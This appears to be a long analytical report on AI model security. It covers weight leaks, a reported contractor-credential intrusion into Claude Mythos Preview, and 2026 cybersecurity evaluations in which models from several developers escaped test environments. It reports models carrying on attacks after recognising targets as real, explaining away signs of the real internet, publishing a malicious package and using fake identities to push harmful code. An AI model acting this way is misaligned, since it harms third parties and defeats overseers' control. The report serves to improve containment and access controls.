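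RAND's revision of June 2024 made only minor changes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn the framework's highest level, which RAND had said nobody could yet achieve, into requirements for data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scheme to the techniques used to build models. Such a technique can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so securing the weights does not protect it.

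RAND notes that one poorly protected copy undermines good security everywhere else. Few university groups could afford SL3, so an interface to the developer's own servers suits them better. A government laboratory may need the weights on site to keep its test questions secret. In that case the developer could install a locked server at the laboratory, with encrypted storage, no internet connection and a rule that two people must approve any administrative access.

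### How much harm the leaks did

Many people in the field thought the LLaMA leak did little harm. The Verge cited the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had written that there seemed to be no documented cases of malicious use of language models, despite repeated warnings. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, said most people lacked the hardware to run the largest version. LLaMA also had not been trained to act as a chatbot, so even basic use took some skill.

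Supporters of open research saw benefits in the leak. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped distribute the leaked model, expected it to be a milestone because people could adapt it to their own needs and run it on a single rented chip. Di Ferrante thought that open models would stop a few companies from monopolising the technology. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the programmer Simon Willison had the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop within weeks, and concludes that openness does more good than harm.

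The evidence for low harm was thin at the time. The Verge published its article five days after the leak, and Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of malicious use left out spam websites and cheating by students. Someone who misuses a model on a private computer leaves no log to search, so an absence of documented cases is weaker evidence than it would be for an API. But the senators, writing three months later, had not found much either. Their examples of LLaMA's use were automated Tinder conversations and a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong answers.

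It is also hard to know how much of the benefit came from the leak. Stanford's researchers built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, and held back its weights while they discussed it with Meta. Other researchers could have applied for access. Meta made Llama 2 available for anyone to download in July 2023, so the leak brought open access to a model of this kind forward by about four and a half months, which limits both the credit and the blame the leaker deserves.

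Both leaks did limited damage, mainly because LLaMA was weaker than the chatbots the public could already use and Mistral had moved on from Miqu. But if someone leaked the weights of a model that is unusually good at finding security holes, a few days of copying would permanently give that ability to anyone with the hardware to run it.

Biderman, who took neither side in the argument about openness, was more worried about trust. She said that when people don't respect good-faith attempts to share technology, it becomes harder for anyone to release it. Researchers who had followed Meta's rules stood to lose most, since after one leak a company may give the next group of academics only API access.

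## Controlling accounts, keys and contractors: the Mythos Preview case

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers still has to decide who can use the model. In April 2026 a small group of outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks with the help of a contractor's access, although Anthropic had offered the model to only about fifty organisations.

### Project Glasswing

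Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in the video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos Preview could also write working attacks on many of these flaws without human guidance.

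Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, and wanted the organisations that maintain important software to fix it before that happened. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners: three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

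Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, so the model's abilities were real. Some people still doubted that it needed such protection. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", though as a competitor he had reason to call its abilities exaggerated.

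On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* cites a report that the programme had reached this size by late May, but Anthropic's own date is more reliable. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access, but does not list those requirements.

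Members could use the model through Anthropic's API or through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each service has its own accounts and permissions, so someone had to apply the restriction correctly in four places. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic also works with a small number of outside vendors on model development. Some of these vendors' workers had logins to Anthropic's models so they could evaluate them, although the workers were not Glasswing partners.

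### The reported intrusion

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. It relied on documents and on a person familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Slashdot's extract, published under the same headline, describes the method in more detail.

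The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to look for information about unreleased models. Its members used bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that Anthropic and other developers had left exposed. One member worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models and its evaluation software. The group then guessed the online location of Mythos Preview from the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said details of this format had come out in a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data.

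Once they had access, the members built simple websites and avoided prompts about hacking, hoping Anthropic would not notice them. The source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

Press accounts differ on what the group guessed. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes it as a web address. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry of RunSafe Security says the group reportedly got in by "just changing a model name". Many APIs use one address for all their models and require each request to name the model, so both descriptions could refer to the same step. In either case, the guess would not have given the group access if the server had refused the contractor's account.

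It is also unclear how the other members connected. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group entered through the contractor's credentials. The contractor may have shared a password, or may have run a program that forwarded other people's requests, as the Sora artists did. A control that stops one of these methods may not stop the other.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) traces Mercor's breach to LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The hacking group TeamPCP hid code in LiteLLM that collected credentials from the computers it ran on. The code was discovered and removed within hours, but developers typically download LiteLLM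 millions of times a day.

Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Nolan reports that it was unclear how the gang obtained the data, and Mercor did not answer specific questions about the claim. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* presents an unbroken chain from LiteLLM to Mercor to Mythos. That account may be right, but Mercor had confirmed only its own breach, and the connection to Mythos comes from the group's source.

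Anthropic had some warning before Mythos Preview launched. Three days earlier, on 4 April, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. Anthropic may not have known by the launch that the stolen data included its naming format, and three days is a short time to search four terabytes. But a developer can take precautions before it finishes such a search. It can assume that anything the supplier knew is now public, replace any credentials the supplier held and check that its other defences would still work.

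### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its vendor environments. It added that it had no evidence the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Everything else about the method comes from one unnamed person, whose account is partly supported by what the group showed reporters.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Anthropic's statement |
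|---|---|---|
| Outsiders used Mythos Preview | The source, screenshots and a live demonstration | Investigating; neither confirms nor denies it |
| They came in through a vendor environment | The source | Says the report it is investigating concerns one |
| A contractor's permission and a guessed location let them in | The source | Does not address it |
| The naming format came from the Mercor breach | The source | Does not address it |
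| They avoided hacking tasks | The source | Does not address it |
| They could use other unreleased models | The source | Does not address it |
| The access did not spread further | No evidence of spread, according to Anthropic | The company's own claim |

The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had a working connection, but it can't show how the group got it or what its members did when no reporter was watching. The source had an obvious reason to describe them as harmless, but also admitted that they had tried to avoid detection, which someone inventing a flattering story would probably have left out.

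Anthropic's statement offers limited reassurance, because someone who sends prompts through a vendor environment can use the model's full abilities without affecting any other system. The statement is also compatible with the claim about other unreleased models, since the same environment may have given access to them too.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so any judgement about which controls failed depends on the source having described the route correctly. Anthropic's June announcement about expanding Project Glasswing doesn't mention the intrusion, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from August, responds to later incidents in which models reached real systems during hacking tests. The date the group lost access is also not public. Quiroz-Gutierrez, relying on Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had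 access.

### Why a hidden address does not protect a model

An address that follows a pattern is easy to guess. If an outsider knows the model's public name and the usual format, and is unsure only about the punctuation, version number and ending, then five possibilities for each give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 addresses. Trying them all at one per second takes about two minutes. The name "Claude Mythos" had been public since Anthropic's leak of internal documents in March.

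A random address would be impractical to guess, because there are about 2 × 10^28 possible strings of twenty letters, far too many to search. But everyone who uses the model needs the address, so copies end up in configuration files, error reports and screenshots at every organisation in the programme. A developer also can't cut off one person's access without moving the model and giving everyone else the new address.

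The server therefore needs to check, on every request, whose credential is being used (authentication) and whether that account may use the requested model (authorisation). If the source is right, the contractor's credential passed authentication, but the authorisation check was either missing or so broad that it covered models the contractor had no reason to use. In that case, anyone with a similar credential could have opened Mythos Preview once they knew what to ask for.

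If a server returns one error message for a model that does not exist and another for a model that the account is not allowed to use, an outsider can discover the names of secret models by trying likely ones. The server should return the same message in both cases.

If the reported route of access is accurate, Anthropic bears most of the responsibility for this particular failure, because it decided which models the vendor's credentials could access. The vendor may well have supervised its worker badly, and The Next Web calls the incident a vendor's security failure as much as a failure to govern the model.

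### Tying a login to one person

A developer should first give each person a separate credential, because every later control depends on knowing who is making a request. As with the Sora tokens, this would not have stopped a willing contractor from lending theirs, but Anthropic could have closed that one account without stopping the vendor's other work.

Vendors' systems can undo this control. Suppose 200 workers log in to a vendor's evaluation website under their own names, and the website forwards all their requests to the developer with a single key. The developer's log shows the 200 people as one user. The developer also can't give them different permissions, so if one worker needs a secret model, the key has to give all 200 access to it. The website should instead pass on a signed record of who made each request, or obtain a separate token for each worker.

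The next control is a second login factor, such as a code from a phone app or a small physical key that plugs into a computer. It protects against stolen passwords, which the malicious code in LiteLLM could have exposed at any company that installed it. But a contractor could still help friends log in by reading out a six-digit code over Discord. A physical key makes this harder because the contractor would have to plug it in for each new login, but a contractor who has already logged in can let a friend use the open session.

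Second factors are harder to use with automated evaluations, because a program that sends thousands of prompts overnight cannot press the button on a security key. The usual solution is to require the second factor when a person requests a token, then let the program use that token for a limited time.

### Checking permission for each model

Requiring a separate permission for each model is the control that best fits the reported route. A new account should start with no access to any model, and someone at the developer should add each model for a stated task. A contractor hired to evaluate a different model would then have received an error when trying to reach Mythos Preview, even if they knew its exact address. The same check would have blocked access to the other unreleased models that the group claimed to have.

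Setting these permissions individually for 500 contractors and 10 models means making 5,000 decisions, and people will approve many of them without thinking. Developers therefore put accounts into groups, such as everyone working on a particular evaluation. But a group with access to "all preview models" recreates the problem, because every member gets access to each new model as soon as an engineer adds it to the list. No existing group should have access to a model with unusual abilities on the day it goes online.

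The permission should also cover the model version and its filters. On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access. Each tier includes the company's most capable models, and the programme offers weaker filters to security professionals who qualify. A system that checked only the model's name could therefore apply the wrong filters to someone approved to use that model.

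Separate permissions are also useful when a developer must withdraw one version quickly. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when an American export order shut down other versions in June, early testers including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

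### Limiting where and for how long a credential works

Network limits make a server accept a credential only when the request comes from an approved location, such as the vendor's office network. Device limits also require the request to come from a registered computer. If Anthropic had required both, a Discord member at home could not have used a borrowed password. The contractor could still have forwarded requests from an approved machine, but software on that machine could have blocked the forwarding program, and the vendor would have had a better chance of detecting it.

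Both limits are awkward for contractors who work from home on their own computers. A vendor can send each of them a laptop that it manages, but laptops cost money and take time to arrive. A virtual desktop is cheaper. It runs in a data centre and the worker views its screen over the internet, so the worker's own machine never holds the credential.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a copied credential is useful. The group reportedly had the model for at least 14 days. If each token had lasted one hour, a member copying them from the contractor would have needed at least 336 tokens to stay connected throughout. Short expiry times are most useful against thieves, such as those who took Drift's tokens in 2025, because they can't renew a token without the original login. They would only have inconvenienced a group with a cooperative contractor, who could have supplied new tokens.

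An evaluation that runs for three days also needs tokens that renew automatically. The credential that renews them becomes the main target for theft, so it should stay in protected storage on the tester's server, where the program that runs the prompts cannot access it.

Every account also needs an expiry date, after which it closes unless someone renews it. It is hard to tell whether this would have helped in April. The extract of Bloomberg's report describes the source as having "performed contract work" evaluating Anthropic's models, which could refer to a finished job, while The Next Web describes the person involved as currently employed by a contractor. An expiry date would have stopped the unauthorised access at its first step if the job was over, but the account would still have been valid if the work was continuing. Expiry dates are worthwhile in either case because they take almost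 no effort, and EM360Tech lists contractors' accounts and forgotten permissions among the places where security usually fails.

The developer should set each contractor account's expiry date from the contract and ask a manager to confirm each renewal, because automatic renewal defeats the purpose of an expiry date. A contractor who evaluates models for six weeks should have an account that closes after six weeks, even if the vendor hopes to offer more work later.

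### Extending the rules to subcontractors

A developer with strict rules for its own staff may still depend on people two or three companies away. Anthropic hired a vendor, the vendor used a contract worker, and the worker belonged to a group that had learned from a breach at another supplier. Each vendor agreement should therefore require the vendor to impose the same controls on anyone it hires, and to put the same requirement in its own contracts.

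Some of these duties are easy to check. The vendor can give the developer a current list of everyone with access, and the developer can compare it with the accounts that have been active. The developer can also forbid the vendor to subcontract work without permission, and require it to report a lost credential or a breach within a day. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) recommends that companies scrutinise their AI vendors more closely, since the group relied on ordinary, well-known techniques.

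Contracts would have done less to stop the address from being guessed. Mercor could have promised to keep Anthropic's naming format secret and still lost it, because the breach came through LiteLLM, a free program written by other people. A supplier can reduce that risk by waiting a few days before installing updates, since the malicious code in LiteLLM lasted only hours. But waiting delays urgent repairs, so the supplier needs a way to install those sooner. The developer can protect itself better by giving suppliers only the details they need and designing its servers so that a leaked address does no harm.

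Punishment is an uncertain deterrent here. The contractor presumably risked losing the job, and Bloomberg's source feared reprisal. Those risks did not prevent the intrusion, and they probably gave the group more reason to hide it. A developer might learn of such problems earlier if it rewarded contractors for reporting that their accounts could open models they weren't authorised to use. Someone curious enough to try guessing an address could then benefit by reporting what they found.

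### Was a leak inevitable?

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the companies in the programme probably had access, and he rightly said that each additional person made the model more likely to reach someone who should not have it.

However, the leak reportedly did not go through any of those companies. If Anthropic had admitted five partners instead of about fifty, the contractor would still have had the same credential and the group could have made the same guess. A permission check on one model would probably have stopped the leak, so calling it inevitable is misleading.

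Lindner's argument is stronger if the headcount includes everyone whose credentials would work, even people the developer never meant to admit. Suppose a developer approves 20 contractors to use a secret model, but its servers would accept credentials from 2,000 contractors for any model. The secret is then exposed to 2,000 people, and removing partners from the official list doesn't remove access for the other 1,980. Checking permission for each model brings the number back to 20, so in this case that check is the most effective way to reduce headcount.

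Anthropic roughly quadrupled the number of organisations in the programme in June, which brings further risks. A leak could still come through a partner's employee, however well Anthropic controls its contractors. Governments may also object to particular partners. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* relays a *WIRED* report that the White House told Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, a South Korean member of Project Glasswing, over alleged links to China. Anthropic complied right away, and SK Telecom denied the links. The report gives no sign that SK Telecom leaked anything, so it is evidence of official concern about partners, not of a second intrusion.

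There is no public evidence that a state gained similar access, and Lindner went too far in concluding that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. The group had a member with a working login, an advantage that a foreign intelligence service would first have to acquire. A similar intrusion by a state is still plausible, because a state could recruit or deceive such a person and would have more time and money than a few enthusiasts. A developer in Anthropic's position could look for evidence by searching its logs for every vendor account that had requested a model outside its assigned work, starting well before 7 April because some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by then.

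## Securing the tester's own systems: the Irregular evaluations

A developer can control every login to a model without controlling the computers a tester lets it operate. In a hacking evaluation, the tester's harness sends the model a task, and the model replies with a command, such as one to list the machines on a network. The harness runs the command on the tester's computers and sends back the result, and the model replies with another command. This cycle often repeats hundreds of times. The weights stay with the developer, but the model can reach the internet if the tester's computers can, so the developer's security depends partly on the tester's firewall.

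Testers often run such evaluations with the model's filters off, so the test environment is the main barrier between the model and other people's systems. In 2026, Irregular's test environment failed to contain models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which broke into systems unrelated to the tests.

### What happened in the tests

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped one of its internal tests and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs for similar incidents. In six of them, Claude models had used Irregular's environment to break into real systems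 at a total of three organisations. Anthropic's prompt had stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company whose name matched a real website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated company, so it found the real website and broke in, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows. In all four runs, it carried on after recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real.

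In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, whose systems the model then entered. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

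In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

The other developers have described their incidents more briefly. OpenAI reported that a model broke into a real website with the same name as its fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) said a model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed those systems. Constantin reports that Google confirmed Gemini had broken into three company systems.

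### When each company knew and disclosed

Irregular, the testing company, published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | Earliest of Anthropic's incidents | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini breaks into three company systems | Constantin |
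| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts its review, stops all its hacking evaluations and finds the three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations | Anthropic |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the other developers concerned | Constantin |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its incidents | Anthropic |
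| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its incident | OpenAI |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident | Willison |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account | Blaze Media |
| 18 September | Bloomberg reports Google's confirmation | Constantin |

Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's began in April. Both dates can be right if Irregular ran the same tests for different customers at different times. The accounts also differ on who notified whom about them. Constantin says Irregular notified the developers, which matches OpenAI's account, but Anthropic found its own incidents and notified Irregular.

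Irregular says it waited for "all relevant customers" to comment before publishing. Google's confirmation came five weeks later. Irregular may not have counted Google as relevant, or its statement may have been wrong.

The accounts differ most on how many things went wrong. Irregular says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different one. Irregular's description of a fictional company with an unlucky name matches OpenAI's incident and Anthropic's first, but not Anthropic's other two, which involved a software package and a scan of 9,000 addresses. All the cases seem to involve internet access that nobody had meant to leave open. That can fairly be called one issue, but it led to several separate break-ins.

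The Record noted that Irregular did not say how many incidents there were. The developers' statements imply at least three affected organisations, the number Anthropic gives, and perhaps as many as eight if each developer's models affected different organisations. The number is probably closer to three, since Irregular says several customers' models attacked the same site.

The companies also describe the cause differently. Meta blames "a misconfiguration by Irregular", and OpenAI blames a misconfigured environment. Anthropic mentions both a misconfiguration and "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". (Constantin attributes the misunderstanding to OpenAI, whose statement doesn't mention one.) If the two companies had different ideas of the correct set-up, both may be at fault. Irregular has promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with customers, which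 suggests that there was at least some misunderstanding.

### Which models were unreleased

Anthropic's research model was certainly unreleased. Mythos 5 probably was too, since in late August Anthropic was still writing rules for "partners with access" to it. Whether Opus 4.7 was unreleased is less clear because Anthropic does not date its four runs. Irregular usually tests a baseline model alongside the one awaiting release, so Opus 4.7 may have been a public model used as the baseline.

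Meta did not name its model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta released that model in July, so it was unreleased if the test took place in May. CyberScoop says that Irregular's tests included non-public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, but OpenAI's statement names GPT-5.6 Sol only in connection with a separate incident at UK AISI. It is unclear whether the version of Google's Gemini involved was already available to the public.

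### The UK institute's runs

UK AISI had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July, in a very different set-up. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

Unlike Irregular, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the models could attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but did not explain what they could do on the open internet.

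In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval, but one of the project's maintainers refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful. The models in Irregular's evaluations had mostly attacked systems they believed were the target, whereas the model at UK AISI went after outsiders to reach the target.

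Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent). The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one model left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later runs found and used them.

The remaining five models did nothing unsanctioned, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved as often as GPT-5.6 Sol would have a 77 per cent chance of completing nine runs without incident, so these results are weak evidence that the other models are safer.

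The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. Detection was much faster than at Irregular, where the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. But the alert came from general security monitoring, up to three days after the behaviour began, because the institute had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran.

### What to check before a test starts

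Both parties need a written agreement on network access. It should list every outside address the test environment may reach, specify who can change the list, and include the prompt's exact wording about internet access. An empty list means no access. If Anthropic and Irregular understood the set-up differently, such an agreement would probably have revealed this before the first run.

A signature can't reveal a mistake in the machines that neither side knows about, so the tester should also use a firewall that blocks all outbound connections except those on an approved list. In a sealed test, the only entry should be the model's own API. The tester can copy any software tools the model needs into the environment beforehand. The list must be narrow. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) attributes an incident with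 a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to a list that permitted too much.

Next, the tester has to check from inside the environment that the block works. The tester can run a short program on the same machine and account that the model will use, and have it try to open a website by name, open one by its numerical address, and look up a name. All three attempts should fail. The same program should then succeed on a computer with normal internet access, which shows that the failures weren't caused by a broken program. The tester should repeat the check whenever the configuration changes. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to finish an evaluation, so the check has to be automatic. Even a perfect result would not rule out an escape through an unknown flaw, which is how OpenAI's models got out of the company's internal test.

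The environment should contain no real credentials, including the key for the model's API. A gateway outside the environment can add the key to each request, so the model never has access to it. Fictional companies need names that can't lead the model to a real website. Internet standards reserve the ending ".test" for this kind of use, though a model might infer from it that the exercise is artificial. Where realism matters, the tester can register the matching domain. If someone else already owns it, the name is unsafe. Irregular says it normally checks its fictional names against existing companies and websites, but it missed this one because the site was little known.

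A live observer should follow the run with the agreed scope at hand. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the event, which works poorly when bad runs are rare. Six of its runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. A random 1 per cent sample would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them, and a 95 per cent chance would have required sampling 39 per cent of all runs. A person can't read that much, so the observer needs software to pick out suspicious steps. Irregular points out that existing tools are little help because they flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test.

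The observer also needs a stop control that cuts the network connection and disables the model's credential. Both parties should be able to use it, and should try it before the test begins. UK AISI's one-hour response was quick for humans, but a model that sends a command every ten seconds can send 360 in that time. The run should also stop if the monitoring fails. American agencies recommended this rule in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

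Each party should name a contact who will answer throughout the test, including at weekends. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and told Irregular the following Monday. UK AISI contained its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

Someone should also confirm that the model can complete the task by the intended route, because UK AISI's prompt sometimes wrongly implied that it could not. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, though in some runs a model broke them even when it had the instructions it needed. The tester should also record which configuration each run used. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should be able to find out months later whether a faulty set-up affected their tests.

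### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in August

On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had asked every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of practices. It acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

OpenAI has been less specific about outside testers. On 4 August it promised to review how it agrees the scope of testing with them, considers requests for internet access and handles incident notifications. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out detailed rules, but these were for the company's own research.

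| Check | Anthropic's practices for outside testers | OpenAI's rules for its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Written agreement on network access | Every prompt states targets, permitted actions and network limits | No equivalent |
| Block on outbound traffic | No internet by default, only the model's API | More controls to keep higher-risk work off the internet |
| Proof of isolation from inside | Check before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape | Continuous simulated attacks, still in development |
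| No real credentials | API keys stay outside the environment | Fewer standing permissions |
| Live observer | Continuous monitoring of reasoning, actions and traffic | Automated monitoring that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes |
| Stop control | Monitoring ends any run that leaves its scope | Staff pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
| Named contact at each party | Monitor alerts a human, with no mention of the other party | Alerts go to OpenAI's own teams |

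Under Anthropic's practices, the tester should write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction remains clear even when the firewall fails. If the model is told it has no access and then finds that it does, it has some reason to think that whatever it can reach is part of the simulation.

The advice to have the model try to escape its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) is riskier to follow. Anthropic wants close human supervision, no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first. The American agencies recommend using AI systems for such tests only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. A well-equipped company can probably meet these conditions, but a small research group might not, and could cause the accident it was trying to prevent. The developer could instead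 test a standard sandbox thoroughly and share it with all its testers.

The agencies' advice is part of ten voluntary practices that the US standards institute NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) quotes the agencies' warning that AI systems will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". The practices are meant for any organisation that trains or evaluates such systems, so they give OpenAI's testers some of the guidance missing from OpenAI's August statements.

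### A supplier's mistake or a risk in the models?

Irregular says the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and most frontier models could easily break into it. Constantin likewise sees it mainly as a supplier-management problem, since one faulty test environment is very different from four developers independently losing control of their models. That is a good reason not to count the four disclosures as four separate warnings. The configuration error also explains how the models got onto the internet, and a working firewall would probably have prevented all the break-ins during Irregular's evaluations.

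Irregular's argument applies to the models' abilities but doesn't explain their behaviour, since a model that can break into a weak site can also stop when it realises that the site is real. Opus 4.7 recognised this four times and carried on each time, while the research model stopped. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it had also identified two alignment problems: reasoning that explained away signs of the real internet, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. This admission is more credible because a company has little to gain from making it.

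UK AISI's runs are better evidence of a risk in the models, because the models had internet access by design and nobody had told them otherwise. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", suggesting a wish granted in a way the wisher never intended. The evidence is still limited because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one model, some prompts were faulty, and the institute cannot say how far the model believed the exercise was fictional.

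To test one possible cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating, then ran it through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that bad training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

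ComplexDiscovery points out that the summer's incidents involved different failures of control: an unknown software flaw at OpenAI, open internet access at Irregular and a loose list of permitted addresses at Moonshot AI. It is hard to blame them all on one supplier, since models from several developers used whatever gap they found. A tester should therefore fix the firewall and assume that the next model will try to get around it.

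### Do tighter rules reduce independent testing?

Anthropic stopped all hacking evaluations on 23 July. It paused internal ones only "briefly", but the external pause was longer, at up to 39 days, and Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had ended. Outside evaluators sometimes get less than a week with a new model, so a pause that long could take up all the time they have to test one. There is little sign of a lasting decline in outside testing, though, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported in late September that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators.

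Tighter rules may further limit what the tests can show. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can underestimate what they could do with the model. Alex Mallen, of the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it was already very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test. UK AISI's answer is to control internet access more finely and require a justification each time, instead of granting it by default. This keeps some realism but takes more work than a sealed or open network.

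Under Anthropic's practices, the company and the tester decide together whether they can reliably halt a test that uses the internet. Anthropic has good reason to be involved, but its involvement also gives it a say in which tests outsiders can run on its models. NPR describes a lopsided relationship between developers and evaluators even without such rules. A developer that refuses a test should give written reasons within a fixed time, so that the tester can propose a safer version or report the refusal.

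Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its own system adds about 20 per cent to the computing it monitors, which would be $10,000 on a test that uses $50,000 of computing. A large developer can easily afford this, but a university group may not. Anthropic's practices also require testers to monitor the model's reasoning, which some testers never see. A developer that makes this a security condition has to show testers the reasoning, which gives some of them deeper access than they have now.

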